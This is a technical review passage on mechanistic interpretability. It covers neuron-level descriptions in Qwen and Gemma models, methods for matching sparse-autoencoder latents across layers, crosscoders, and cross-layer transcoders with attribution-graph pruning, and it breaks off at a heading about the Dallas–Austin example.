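In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

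They began by testing how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Only a small share of neurons therefore matter much for any given token, but that share differs from token to token, so a neuron removed for one may matter for another. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which are also the ones people can describe most precisely.

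The result looks less impressive in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) notes that the Goodfire team kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but kept all of a shared expert that is active on every token. If the shared expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

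The same study measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for dense models, which have no experts and use every neuron on every token.

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
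| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the total number of neurons grows much faster. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on a single token. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token on average, at one layer. The comparison is rough, because those SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Even so, understanding what a large dense model does on one token would mean examining far more neurons than latents.

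Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be less selective than they look. They look selective partly because the router sends each expert only certain kinds of token. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

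Keeping the strongest activations is a crude way to choose neurons, though, because a neuron can be strongly active but irrelevant to the answer. Researchers at the nonprofit Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and still faithful to the model's behaviour. inneratom-ai credits this work as foundational. A particular behaviour may therefore involve far fewer neurons than the table suggests.

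### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

A neuron that matters only when it fires strongly could still fire strongly for unrelated reasons. To test this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped firings for which these neurons were similar into what they called modes. Two passages that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the same neurons are involved in both.

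Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. The rest usually had a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Modes are an improvement on asking whether the top passages look alike, because they depend on what the network does when the neuron fires. But the number of modes also depends on how similar two sets of neighbours must be to count as one group, and the analyst has to choose that threshold. Using neurons was supposed to avoid this kind of choice. Analysts would all list the same neurons but might list different meanings for them.

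### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron by running experiments on it, and published an online atlas of the neurons. They then tested what a separate judge model could do with the descriptions.

In one test, the judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because most random text has nothing to do with Colorado, so a vague label such as "the western United States" would do nearly as well as an exact one. A better test would use passages about Utah or Wyoming as the alternative.

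A judge with 95% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 10,000, and the judge errs on 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron fires strongly in them. Among 10,000 passages, it would probably flag the right one, along with about 500 wrong ones. The actual errors may fall mostly on passages where the neuron does fire, which would make false alarms rarer, but a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

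The simulation test is harder. The judge estimated the neuron's activation on each token from the description, and the researchers replaced the real values with those estimates. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the description would undo about 0.006. The test measures whether a description is good enough to stand in for the neuron, but only for strong activations.

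The judge could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description identifies something that drives the neuron. However, a description that is too narrow could also pass this test, because the judge needs only one kind of text that activates the neuron.

All of these results depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what those texts contained and proposes trying the methods on jailbreaks, gibberish, strings known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The description of the Colorado neuron would probably fail this test on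 most texts, because a reader can see that they mention Colorado. A description is much more useful when it identifies something the prompt doesn't show.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron that fires on many different inputs always writes the same vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they used a tool called the J-lens to read a neuron's output vector as tokens.

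One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an existing automated description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the name when its activation is negative, because its gate is open only then.

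A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's 90%. It doesn't show how many different situations activate a neuron, so someone trying to predict when the "John" neuron will fire would still need to know every occasion on which the model has a use for that name. It may also miss concepts that the J-lens can't express as tokens.

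Researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Some had worried that each layer might use its own code, so that a description written for one layer wouldn't help in reading another. If the code is approximately shared, neurons from different layers can go into one list, which people can search for all the neurons whose outputs relate to the same thing.

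Their results on facts fit an inventory less well. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could follow how the model recalls it. But the list has entries only for those concepts, not for the fact itself.

Neurons also work reasonably well as detectors. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to flag harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained for the task. This suggests that the neurons' descriptions are informative, but that a single neuron often captures only part of a category such as harmful text.

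### Weak activations and the meaning of "one job"

Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% figure depends on how strong a response must be to count. The neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these weak responses gives each neuron more functions, although usually related ones. When he considered only strong activations in a few small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

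Some of the extra functions that neurons appear to have are artifacts of the tools used to study them. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated uses until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had analyzed only the text before each firing, not the text that followed.

These are fair points, but they depend heavily on the auditor's judgment, and Cammarata is not a neutral rater of his own hypothesis. A blind test like the 2023 one would be much more convincing than a revised percentage if it were run on modern models, with the threshold for weak activations and the meaning of "related" fixed beforehand. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

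Each weak activation has a small effect, but thousands of them together have a large one, so the Gemma 3 models can't lose more than about four fifths of their activations without exceeding the 2.9% limit. The descriptions fit the weak activations worst. SAE latents have the same weakness, as the Arabic latent showed, so this is more a reason to doubt short descriptions in general than to prefer dictionaries.

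### What a list of neurons leaves out

Only MLP blocks have neurons in this sense, so even a list with a perfect description of every neuron would omit what the attention blocks do. If a model answers a question by copying a name from the start of a document, attention does the copying, and this affects a neuron's activation only if a later MLP block reads the result. Researchers can train SAEs on the output of attention blocks, but then they have to choose a dictionary instead of using a ready-made list.

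Neurons also don't match the features in dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of latents from their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary with all the neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron's activity correlated above 0.3 with the latent's.

That figure somewhat overstates the mismatch, because correlation gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and a neuron jumps to 20 times its usual background level on exactly those tokens. The neuron would be an excellent detector for the latent, but its small fluctuations on the other 9,999 tokens would keep the correlation at about 0.2. However, Templeton and colleagues also inspected a few of the best-matching neurons and saw almost no resemblance in meaning between them and the latents.

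The two lists probably describe different things. A neuron is one of many contributors to the residual stream, while a latent in a residual-stream dictionary stands for something the stream contains after many neurons and attention blocks have written to it. A model could represent San Francisco through easily described neurons for California, large cities, bridges and fog, without having a San Francisco neuron.

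Anyone using the neuron list would then have to find the right combination of neurons. Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons form about 14 quadrillion groups of three, and the list doesn't show which groups the model uses together.

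## Following a feature from layer to layer

Suppose the separate dictionaries for twenty layers of a model each contain a latent for San Francisco. These latents could be counted as one feature or as twenty. The choice makes a large difference to the total. One set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents at each of 12 layers, or about 295,000 in all. If every latent in the first layer continued unchanged to the last, the 295,000 latents would represent only 24,576 features.

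Some continuity is likely because layers only add to the residual stream. If the stream contains three units of the San Francisco direction and the next layer writes nothing along that direction, it will still contain three units.

Two latents in different layers can have the same direction, which means that their decoder vectors point almost the same way. They can have the same firing pattern, which means that they are active on the same tokens. Or one can cause the other, so that removing the earlier latent changes how strongly the later one fires. Each relation can hold without the others:

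- A layer could read San Francisco from one direction and write it again in another. The two latents would fire together but point different ways.
- Two latents could point the same way, but one might have a higher threshold and miss weak mentions of the city.
- A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge could help cause a later latent for San Francisco, although they represent different things.

### Matching latents by direction

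Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match features between layers by solving an assignment problem. They pair each latent in one layer with exactly one latent in another, choosing the pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between the weights of the paired latents. The method needs only the weights of the two SAEs, not text. For decoder vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the best pairing has the largest total cosine similarity.

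Here is an invented example with three latents in each of two layers.

| Earlier layer | San Francisco (later) | Bay Area landmarks (later) | Legal citations (later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Californian cities | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Semicolons | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The latents can be matched in six ways. Matching the two San Francisco latents with each other gives a total of at most 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 1.45. The highest total is 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.80, which comes from matching the earlier San Francisco latent with the Bay Area landmarks latent, and the Californian cities latent with the later San Francisco latent. This also pairs semicolons with legal citations, because every latent must have a partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one-to-one.

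Another rule matches each later latent to the closest earlier one. In the example, the later San Francisco latent and the Bay Area landmarks latent both match the earlier San Francisco latent, which seems to have split. With a similarity cut-off of 0.7, the legal citations latent counts as new. The Californian cities latent seems to vanish because it isn't the closest match for any later latent, even though its similarity to the later San Francisco latent is 0.80. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds, the two rules gave nearly the same matches. The rules could differ more between layers, where features may really split and merge.

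Activation vectors also tend to get longer in later layers, and the thresholds of JumpReLU latents grow with them. To account for this difference in scale, Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder vector by its latent's threshold and rescale the encoder so that the SAE's output stays the same. A language model that compared the latents' descriptions judged the matches to be better with this correction.

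In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) build feature-flow graphs by linking each latent to the closest earlier latent. They compare it with latents in the residual stream before the layer and in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks.

| Similarity to the earlier stream | Similarity to a block's output | Likely origin |
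|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the layer before |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by the block |
| Low | High | New, created by the block |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating this for one layer after another gives a graph of where a latent came from. Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the links were causal in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the closest predecessor switched off a latent much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. But for predecessors in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, it made little difference which one they removed.

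### Matching latents by when they fire

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) compares the activations of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small over 10 million tokens. Its main measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two latents rise and fall in exact proportion. It also measures how often each latent in a pair fires when the other does.

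These one-way measures can show how features combine. A layer 2 latent for Estonia fired almost only when two layer 1 latents had both fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This resembles a logical AND. A latent for the word "Life" fired almost every time either of two narrower latents did, which resembles an OR.

Matching can also expose wrong descriptions. Two latents in neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.998, but one was described as "names followed by a country or position" and the other as the word "aur". The researchers looked at the passages and found that both responded to "aur".

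Correlation between two latents is weak evidence that the earlier one causes the later one to fire. When Balcells and colleagues removed earlier latents one at a time, the effect on the later latent tended to be larger for more correlated pairs, but the relationship was weak. This test can miss causes, because a similar latent may keep the later one active. Correlations are also unreliable for rare latents, which may fire together only a few times in 10 million tokens.

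A more recent method combines firing patterns with geometry. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match two latents from different layers as follows:

1. For each latent, they collect the tokens on which it fires most strongly and give stronger activations more weight.
2. They look up the activation vectors of all these tokens at one common layer. Each latent becomes a weighted cloud of points in the same space.
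3. They compute the lowest cost of moving one cloud's weight onto the other, where cost is weight times distance.

For example, suppose one latent has half its weight at position 0 on a line and half at position 2, while another has half at 1 and half at 2. The smallest shift that makes them match moves half the weight by one step, so the distance is 0.5. Two latents can be close even if they share no top tokens, as long as they fire in similar contexts.

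Cao and colleagues matched 100 latents in each of several settings and asked a language model whether each pair had similar descriptions. The table shows the share of pairs the model judged similar.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Closest direction | One-to-one pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
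| GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layers 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The large advantage on Gemma is probably due in large part to the source of the latents. The GPT-2 latents describe the residual stream, where a direction can carry over from layer to layer. The Gemma latents describe the outputs of MLP blocks, and a block need not repeat what an earlier block has already written. The test also somewhat favours optimal transport, because both the descriptions and the clouds come from the tokens that activate each latent. When the researchers substituted matched latents into the models, the loss was almost the same for all three methods in most settings.

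Matching features across many layers is difficult even in the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues build long paths from single steps because meanings change too much for direct comparison. But when Cao and colleagues chained single steps from layer 5 to layer 11 of GPT-2, only 7–8% of the pairs were similar, compared with 20–22% when they matched directly by direction. On Gemma, chaining made little difference. Small changes also add up along a chain. If each layer turned a direction in a new plane, so that neighbours had a similarity of 0.9, the similarity between the two ends would fall to about 0.66 after four layers, below a cut-off of 0.7 that every neighbouring pair would pass.

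### One dictionary for several layers

Researchers can avoid matching features between layers by training one dictionary on several layers at once. The simplest version, from *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), is an ordinary SAE trained on the residual stream vectors of every layer. Each latent has one direction for the whole model, and researchers can see which layers it fires at. This SAE reconstructs the vectors about as well as single-layer SAEs do. A feature whose direction changes between layers would still need several latents. To allow for this, the researchers applied a learned transformation to each layer's vectors before encoding them, but this did not clearly increase the number of layers at which latents fired.

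A crosscoder lets the direction change. It has an encoder and a decoder for each layer but only one set of strengths:

z = S(ReLU(Σ_l E_lᵀ x_l + b))

x̂_l = D_l z + c_l

Here x_l is the activation vector at layer l, E_l and D_l are that layer's encoder and decoder, and b and c_l are constants. The function S keeps only a few latents active. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the layers. Because all layers share z, a crosscoder can't represent a latent that is strong in early layers and weak in late ones on one token but the reverse on another.

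The strengths can also be kept sparse with a penalty like that of the basic SAE. One version adds this term to the loss:

λ Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

The decoder vector d_i,l is latent i's direction at layer l, and its length shows how much the latent contributes there. If a latent has long decoder vectors at many layers, its feature therefore seems to persist across them.

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent's decoder lengths show how many layers it takes information from. They trained crosscoders on eight places in the middle layers of each of four models, keeping an average of 64 latents active per token instead of using a sparsity penalty. They scored how evenly each latent's decoder lengths were spread, from 1 for a single layer to 8 for an equal spread. The average in Pythia-410M was above 7. They then replaced the input from one layer at a time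 with zeros and measured how much each latent's strength changed. Dividing the total change by the largest single change gives a score on the same scale. For example, changes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, with none at the other layers, give a score of 2. The average on this second score was only about 2, so a typical latent took its information from about two layers.

The feature may still be present in the other six layers. A crosscoder might read the San Francisco feature wherever it is clearest and still reconstruct it correctly at every layer. But if the latent hardly reads from a layer, its decoder vector there may only reflect something that tends to occur with the feature.

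Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways. They built the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared parts. During training, they also randomly hid 5% of the layer inputs while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild every layer. The table shows results for Pythia-410M. The last column is the average F1 score for detecting categories such as topics and programming languages.

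| Dictionary | Layers a latent draws on | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1, by design | 65.0 |
| Crosscoder | About 2 | 47.4 |
| Shared parts only | About 2 | 74.3 |
| Shared parts and hidden layers | About 4 | 68.1 |

The shared parts account for the improvement in detection. Hiding layers doubled the number of layers that latents drew on but lowered the score, so latents that span more layers are not necessarily better detectors. In one such dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the latents that drew on many layers included some for US states and cities, while those that drew on one layer included some for digits and closing brackets. All these results come from single training runs.

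Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, instead choose one layer for each token. At each layer, they take the dot product of the activation vector and the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then standardize the results across layers. They choose the layer with the highest score, which seems most important for the prediction, and train a single SAE on the chosen vectors. On layers 3–11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this SAE had 5,319 latents that met their criteria for interpretability, compared with 2,916 for a TopK SAE trained on one layer.

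Putting the reconstruction back into the model even lowered its loss by 0.20. The method uses the correct next token to choose a layer, but that doesn't explain the improvement, since the result was almost the same when the researchers used the model's own best guess instead.

ScopeSAE makes a larger dictionary useful, but it provides little evidence about whether features continue from layer to layer, because it encodes only one layer per token. Of 100 sampled latents, 87 drew all their vectors from a single layer. RouteSAE, an earlier method that learns to choose layers that are easy to reconstruct, chose the same layer 99.4% of the time.

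The newest of these methods, from *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains them to fit together. Training starts at the last layer, where the latents must reproduce the model's output, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, the latents predict the next layer's activation vector. The next layer's encoder turns this prediction into latents, and training pushes them to match those it produces from the real vector.

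To measure how closely the layers fit together, Kaneko and colleagues took the fixed link strengths, or virtual weights, from each latent to every latent in the next layer. They calculated what share of the total belongs to the five strongest links. In GPT-2 Large, the share was 54.5% for their method, 37.4% for crosscoders and 23.1% for ordinary SAEs. Their method had the highest share in all eight models they tested.

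### Whether training creates the continuity

A joint dictionary may find continuity because its training rewards it. Suppose a crosscoder can use 64 latents per token to rebuild eight layers. A single latent for San Francisco uses one of the 64, while a separate latent for each layer would use eight. This limit favours shared latents, even when the layers represent only loosely related things. The penalty given above doesn't have this bias. For one shared latent, it is the latent's strength times the sum of its eight decoder lengths, and eight separate latents with the same strength and lengths add up to the same total.

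The hidden-layer experiment gives direct evidence for the objection. Every run used Pythia-410M, but the average latent drew on two layers or four depending on how the researchers trained the dictionary. The number of layers a latent spans is therefore partly a result of the method.

The objection applies even more clearly to sparse-to-sparse learning, which trains latents to be predictable from one layer to the next. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and ran several controls. They used a linear formula to predict the next layer's latent scores, before the weak ones are set to zero, from the current layer's scores. With their method, the formula explained 0.587 of the variation, averaged over eight models. A control that carried the activation vector over unchanged reached 0.323, so much of the continuity would be there without special training.

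Another control used a learned direct map from one layer's latents to the next. Its five strongest links had 76.6% of the total strength, more than for the full method, but the predictable share was only 0.309. Links in the weights can therefore be strong even when the latents' activity does not match closely across layers.

A better test uses something that wasn't used in training. The researchers took 50 latents from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large, paired each with its strongest link in the next layer, and had a language model describe all of them. A second language model, which wasn't told the method, judged that 72% of the pairs represented the same concept, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs. This is good evidence that many of the matches are real. It doesn't show how many of the model's features persist across layers, because a dictionary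 trained this way may favour persistent features and leave out short-lived ones.

Forcing layers to share latents doesn't always create continuity between them. When Kaneko and colleagues gave every layer the same encoder, the five strongest links in GPT-2 Large made up only 20.7% of the total, a smaller share than in ordinary SAEs.

Separately trained dictionaries are safer for counting how many layers a feature lasts, but they can exaggerate change. Judging by the seed study of GPT-2, about a quarter of the latents would seem to disappear even between two dictionaries trained on the same layer.

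### How long features last

The clearest count comes from GPT-2 Small, where Balcells and colleagues treated a latent as continuing if its correlation with a latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this rule, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, with the share rising to 80% in the later layers. Some lasted much longer, such as a latent for the word "panic" that continued from layer 0 to layer 6 with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step.

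The researchers chose the 0.95 cut-off by judging when pairs of descriptions seemed equivalent, and a lower one would give more continuity. They also checked whether vanished latents remained in the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no evidence that they did. They suggest that the features may have split or merged.

In Gemma 2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues followed latents from layers 10, 12 and 20. The descriptions gradually became less similar but still clearly resembled each other for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had descriptions with the same meaning. This may be partly because the dictionaries differ in how many latents are active per token, with averages of 141 for layer 2, 59 for layer 3 and 125 for layer 4. Matching worked better when the researchers used dictionaries with closer averages.

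They also tried skipping a layer by replacing each active latent with its match in the next layer. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But reconstructing the earlier vector and using it in place of the later one eventually worked about as well, so the result may mostly show that the residual stream changes slowly.

Laptev and colleagues found three stages in the same model. Up to about layer 5, many active latents had no active predecessor. From layer 6 to layer 15, the mix of origins was fairly stable. From layer 16, more latents came from the earlier stream, and after layer 18 the MLP blocks contributed fewer new ones.

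Turnover therefore seems to rise towards the end of GPT-2 Small and fall towards the end of Gemma 2 2B. The models may differ, but the studies also use different rules for deciding whether a feature continues. Balcells and colleagues require nearly identical firing, while Laptev and colleagues require only that the closest earlier latent is also active. A feature that gradually becomes more specific would count as gone under the stricter rule but as continuing under the looser one. GPT-2 Small has such features, including a layer 2 latent for "evidence" in law, economics and science that leads to a layer 4 latent for evidence in court.

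Kaneko and colleagues followed 20 chains of latents through the layers of GPT-2 Large. A latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Two latents for attribution merged, and one for local grammar gradually lost its successor. These examples don't show how common each outcome is.

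The GPT-2 Small figures give a rough count of distinct features. The 12 dictionaries would contain about 160,000 distinct features if half of the latents were new at each of the eleven steps between layers, and about 241,000 if 80% were new. The number should lie between these under the strict rule, and a looser rule would lower it. San Francisco at twenty layers would count as about four features by the five-layer figure from Gemma 2 2B, but the resemblance between layers fades gradually, so there is no obvious place to divide one feature from the next.

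## Tracing the links between features on one prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorized the answer. A list of the latents active at each layer can't settle this, because even if it includes a latent for Texas, it doesn't show whether the Dallas latent activated the Texas latent or whether the Texas latent affected the answer.

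The MLP blocks between two SAE latents make it hard to trace one latent's effect on the other. Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two latents. Raising p from 0 to 1 has no effect when q is 0, but raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 when q is 1. The strength of the link from the first latent therefore depends on the second. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, add that a typical SAE latent combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit traced through them can become too large to study.

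In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents anyway and called them sparse feature circuits. Because of the nonlinearities, this approach has to estimate how much each latent matters. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) compares it with the newer method described below, on one question about the winners of a German basketball league. Both methods found similar latents for dates, but the SAE circuit lacked some that the newer method found in layers 4–7.

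### Replacing an MLP block with a transcoder

The newer method avoids the neurons by replacing each MLP block with a transcoder. While an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder reads the vector x that goes into an MLP block and learns to predict the vector y that comes out:

a = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

ŷ = W_d a + b_d

Training makes ŷ close to y while keeping the strengths in a sparse, as in an SAE.

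The links between transcoder latents are much simpler, as a short derivation in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows. A later latent t takes the dot product of the residual stream with its encoder vector e_t. Since the stream is a sum of earlier outputs, an earlier latent s with strength a_s and decoder vector d_s contributes

a_s (d_s · e_t)

If the strength is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 2, regardless of how active the other latents are. This covers only what passes directly along the residual stream, and attention adds other routes.

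It's unclear whether transcoders are as accurate as SAEs. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models but did worse at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B.

### Letting a latent write to later layers

Models often strengthen the same information at one layer after another. With a separate transcoder for each layer, each repetition adds a step to the circuit. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen latents on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

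They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its latents reads from one layer, unlike those of a crosscoder, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer l adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_{k→l} a_k

Here a_k holds the strengths of the latents that read from layer k, and W_{k→l} holds their decoder vectors for layer l. Ameisen and colleagues train all the layers together to minimize

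Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖w_i‖ a_i)

The vector w_i joins all of latent i's decoder vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises and then levels off at 1, so increasing the activation of an already strongly active latent adds little to the penalty.

The CLT merged the chain of Copenhagen latents into a few latents at layer 1. In an example graph about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

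CLTs take a lot of compute to train because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 36 layers needs 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest Haiku CLT had an average of 235 active latents per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

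### The replacement model

If a CLT captured everything the MLP blocks do, its predictions could replace the blocks' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call a model with this substitution a replacement model. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a CLT with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 Small.

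One reason for the mismatches is that errors build up. A small error at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT never saw such inputs in training. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make a local replacement model with three changes:

1. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each token takes from earlier ones.
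3. They freeze the normalization denominators, which are the numbers the model divides by to keep its vectors at a standard scale.

When its attention pattern is frozen, an attention block only computes a sum of linearly transformed vectors with fixed weights. Normalization, when its scale is also frozen, multiplies by a constant. The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' thresholds.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This isn't evidence that the CLT is any good, because the error terms correct whatever it gets wrong. The outputs would match even if the CLT had learned nothing.

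### Edges and error nodes

An attribution graph is a chart of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely output tokens and the error terms. The edge from latent s to latent t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_l d_{s,l}ᵀ J_l e_t

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The vector d_{s,l} is what s writes at layer l for each unit of strength, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The matrix J_l describes how a vector written at layer l on the source token reaches the target, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. (An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own pattern.)

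Suppose a Dallas latent has strength 4 and one attention head carries its output to a later token with weight 0.5. After the head's linear transformation, the Dallas latent's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the Texas latent's encoder vector. The edge from the Dallas latent to the Texas latent is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the Texas latent also receives 0.5 from a latent for "state" and −0.2 from an error node, its total input is 1.5. Without the Dallas latent, it would be 0.3, which might be too little for the Texas latent to fire.

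A latent's incoming edges always add up to its input. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace them further back.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If N is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node along all paths is

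B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. If Texas gets 60% of its input from Dallas, and the answer gets 50% of its input from Texas, this path gives Dallas an influence of 30% on the answer.

The researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The table shows how the node threshold affects the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from errors or pruned nodes.

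| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, the researchers group latents with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three latents for the word "digital" played the same role in another acronym, where only the letter D mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the cases they needed. The simple diagrams in their papers therefore depend partly on their judgment.

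### From Dallas to Austin

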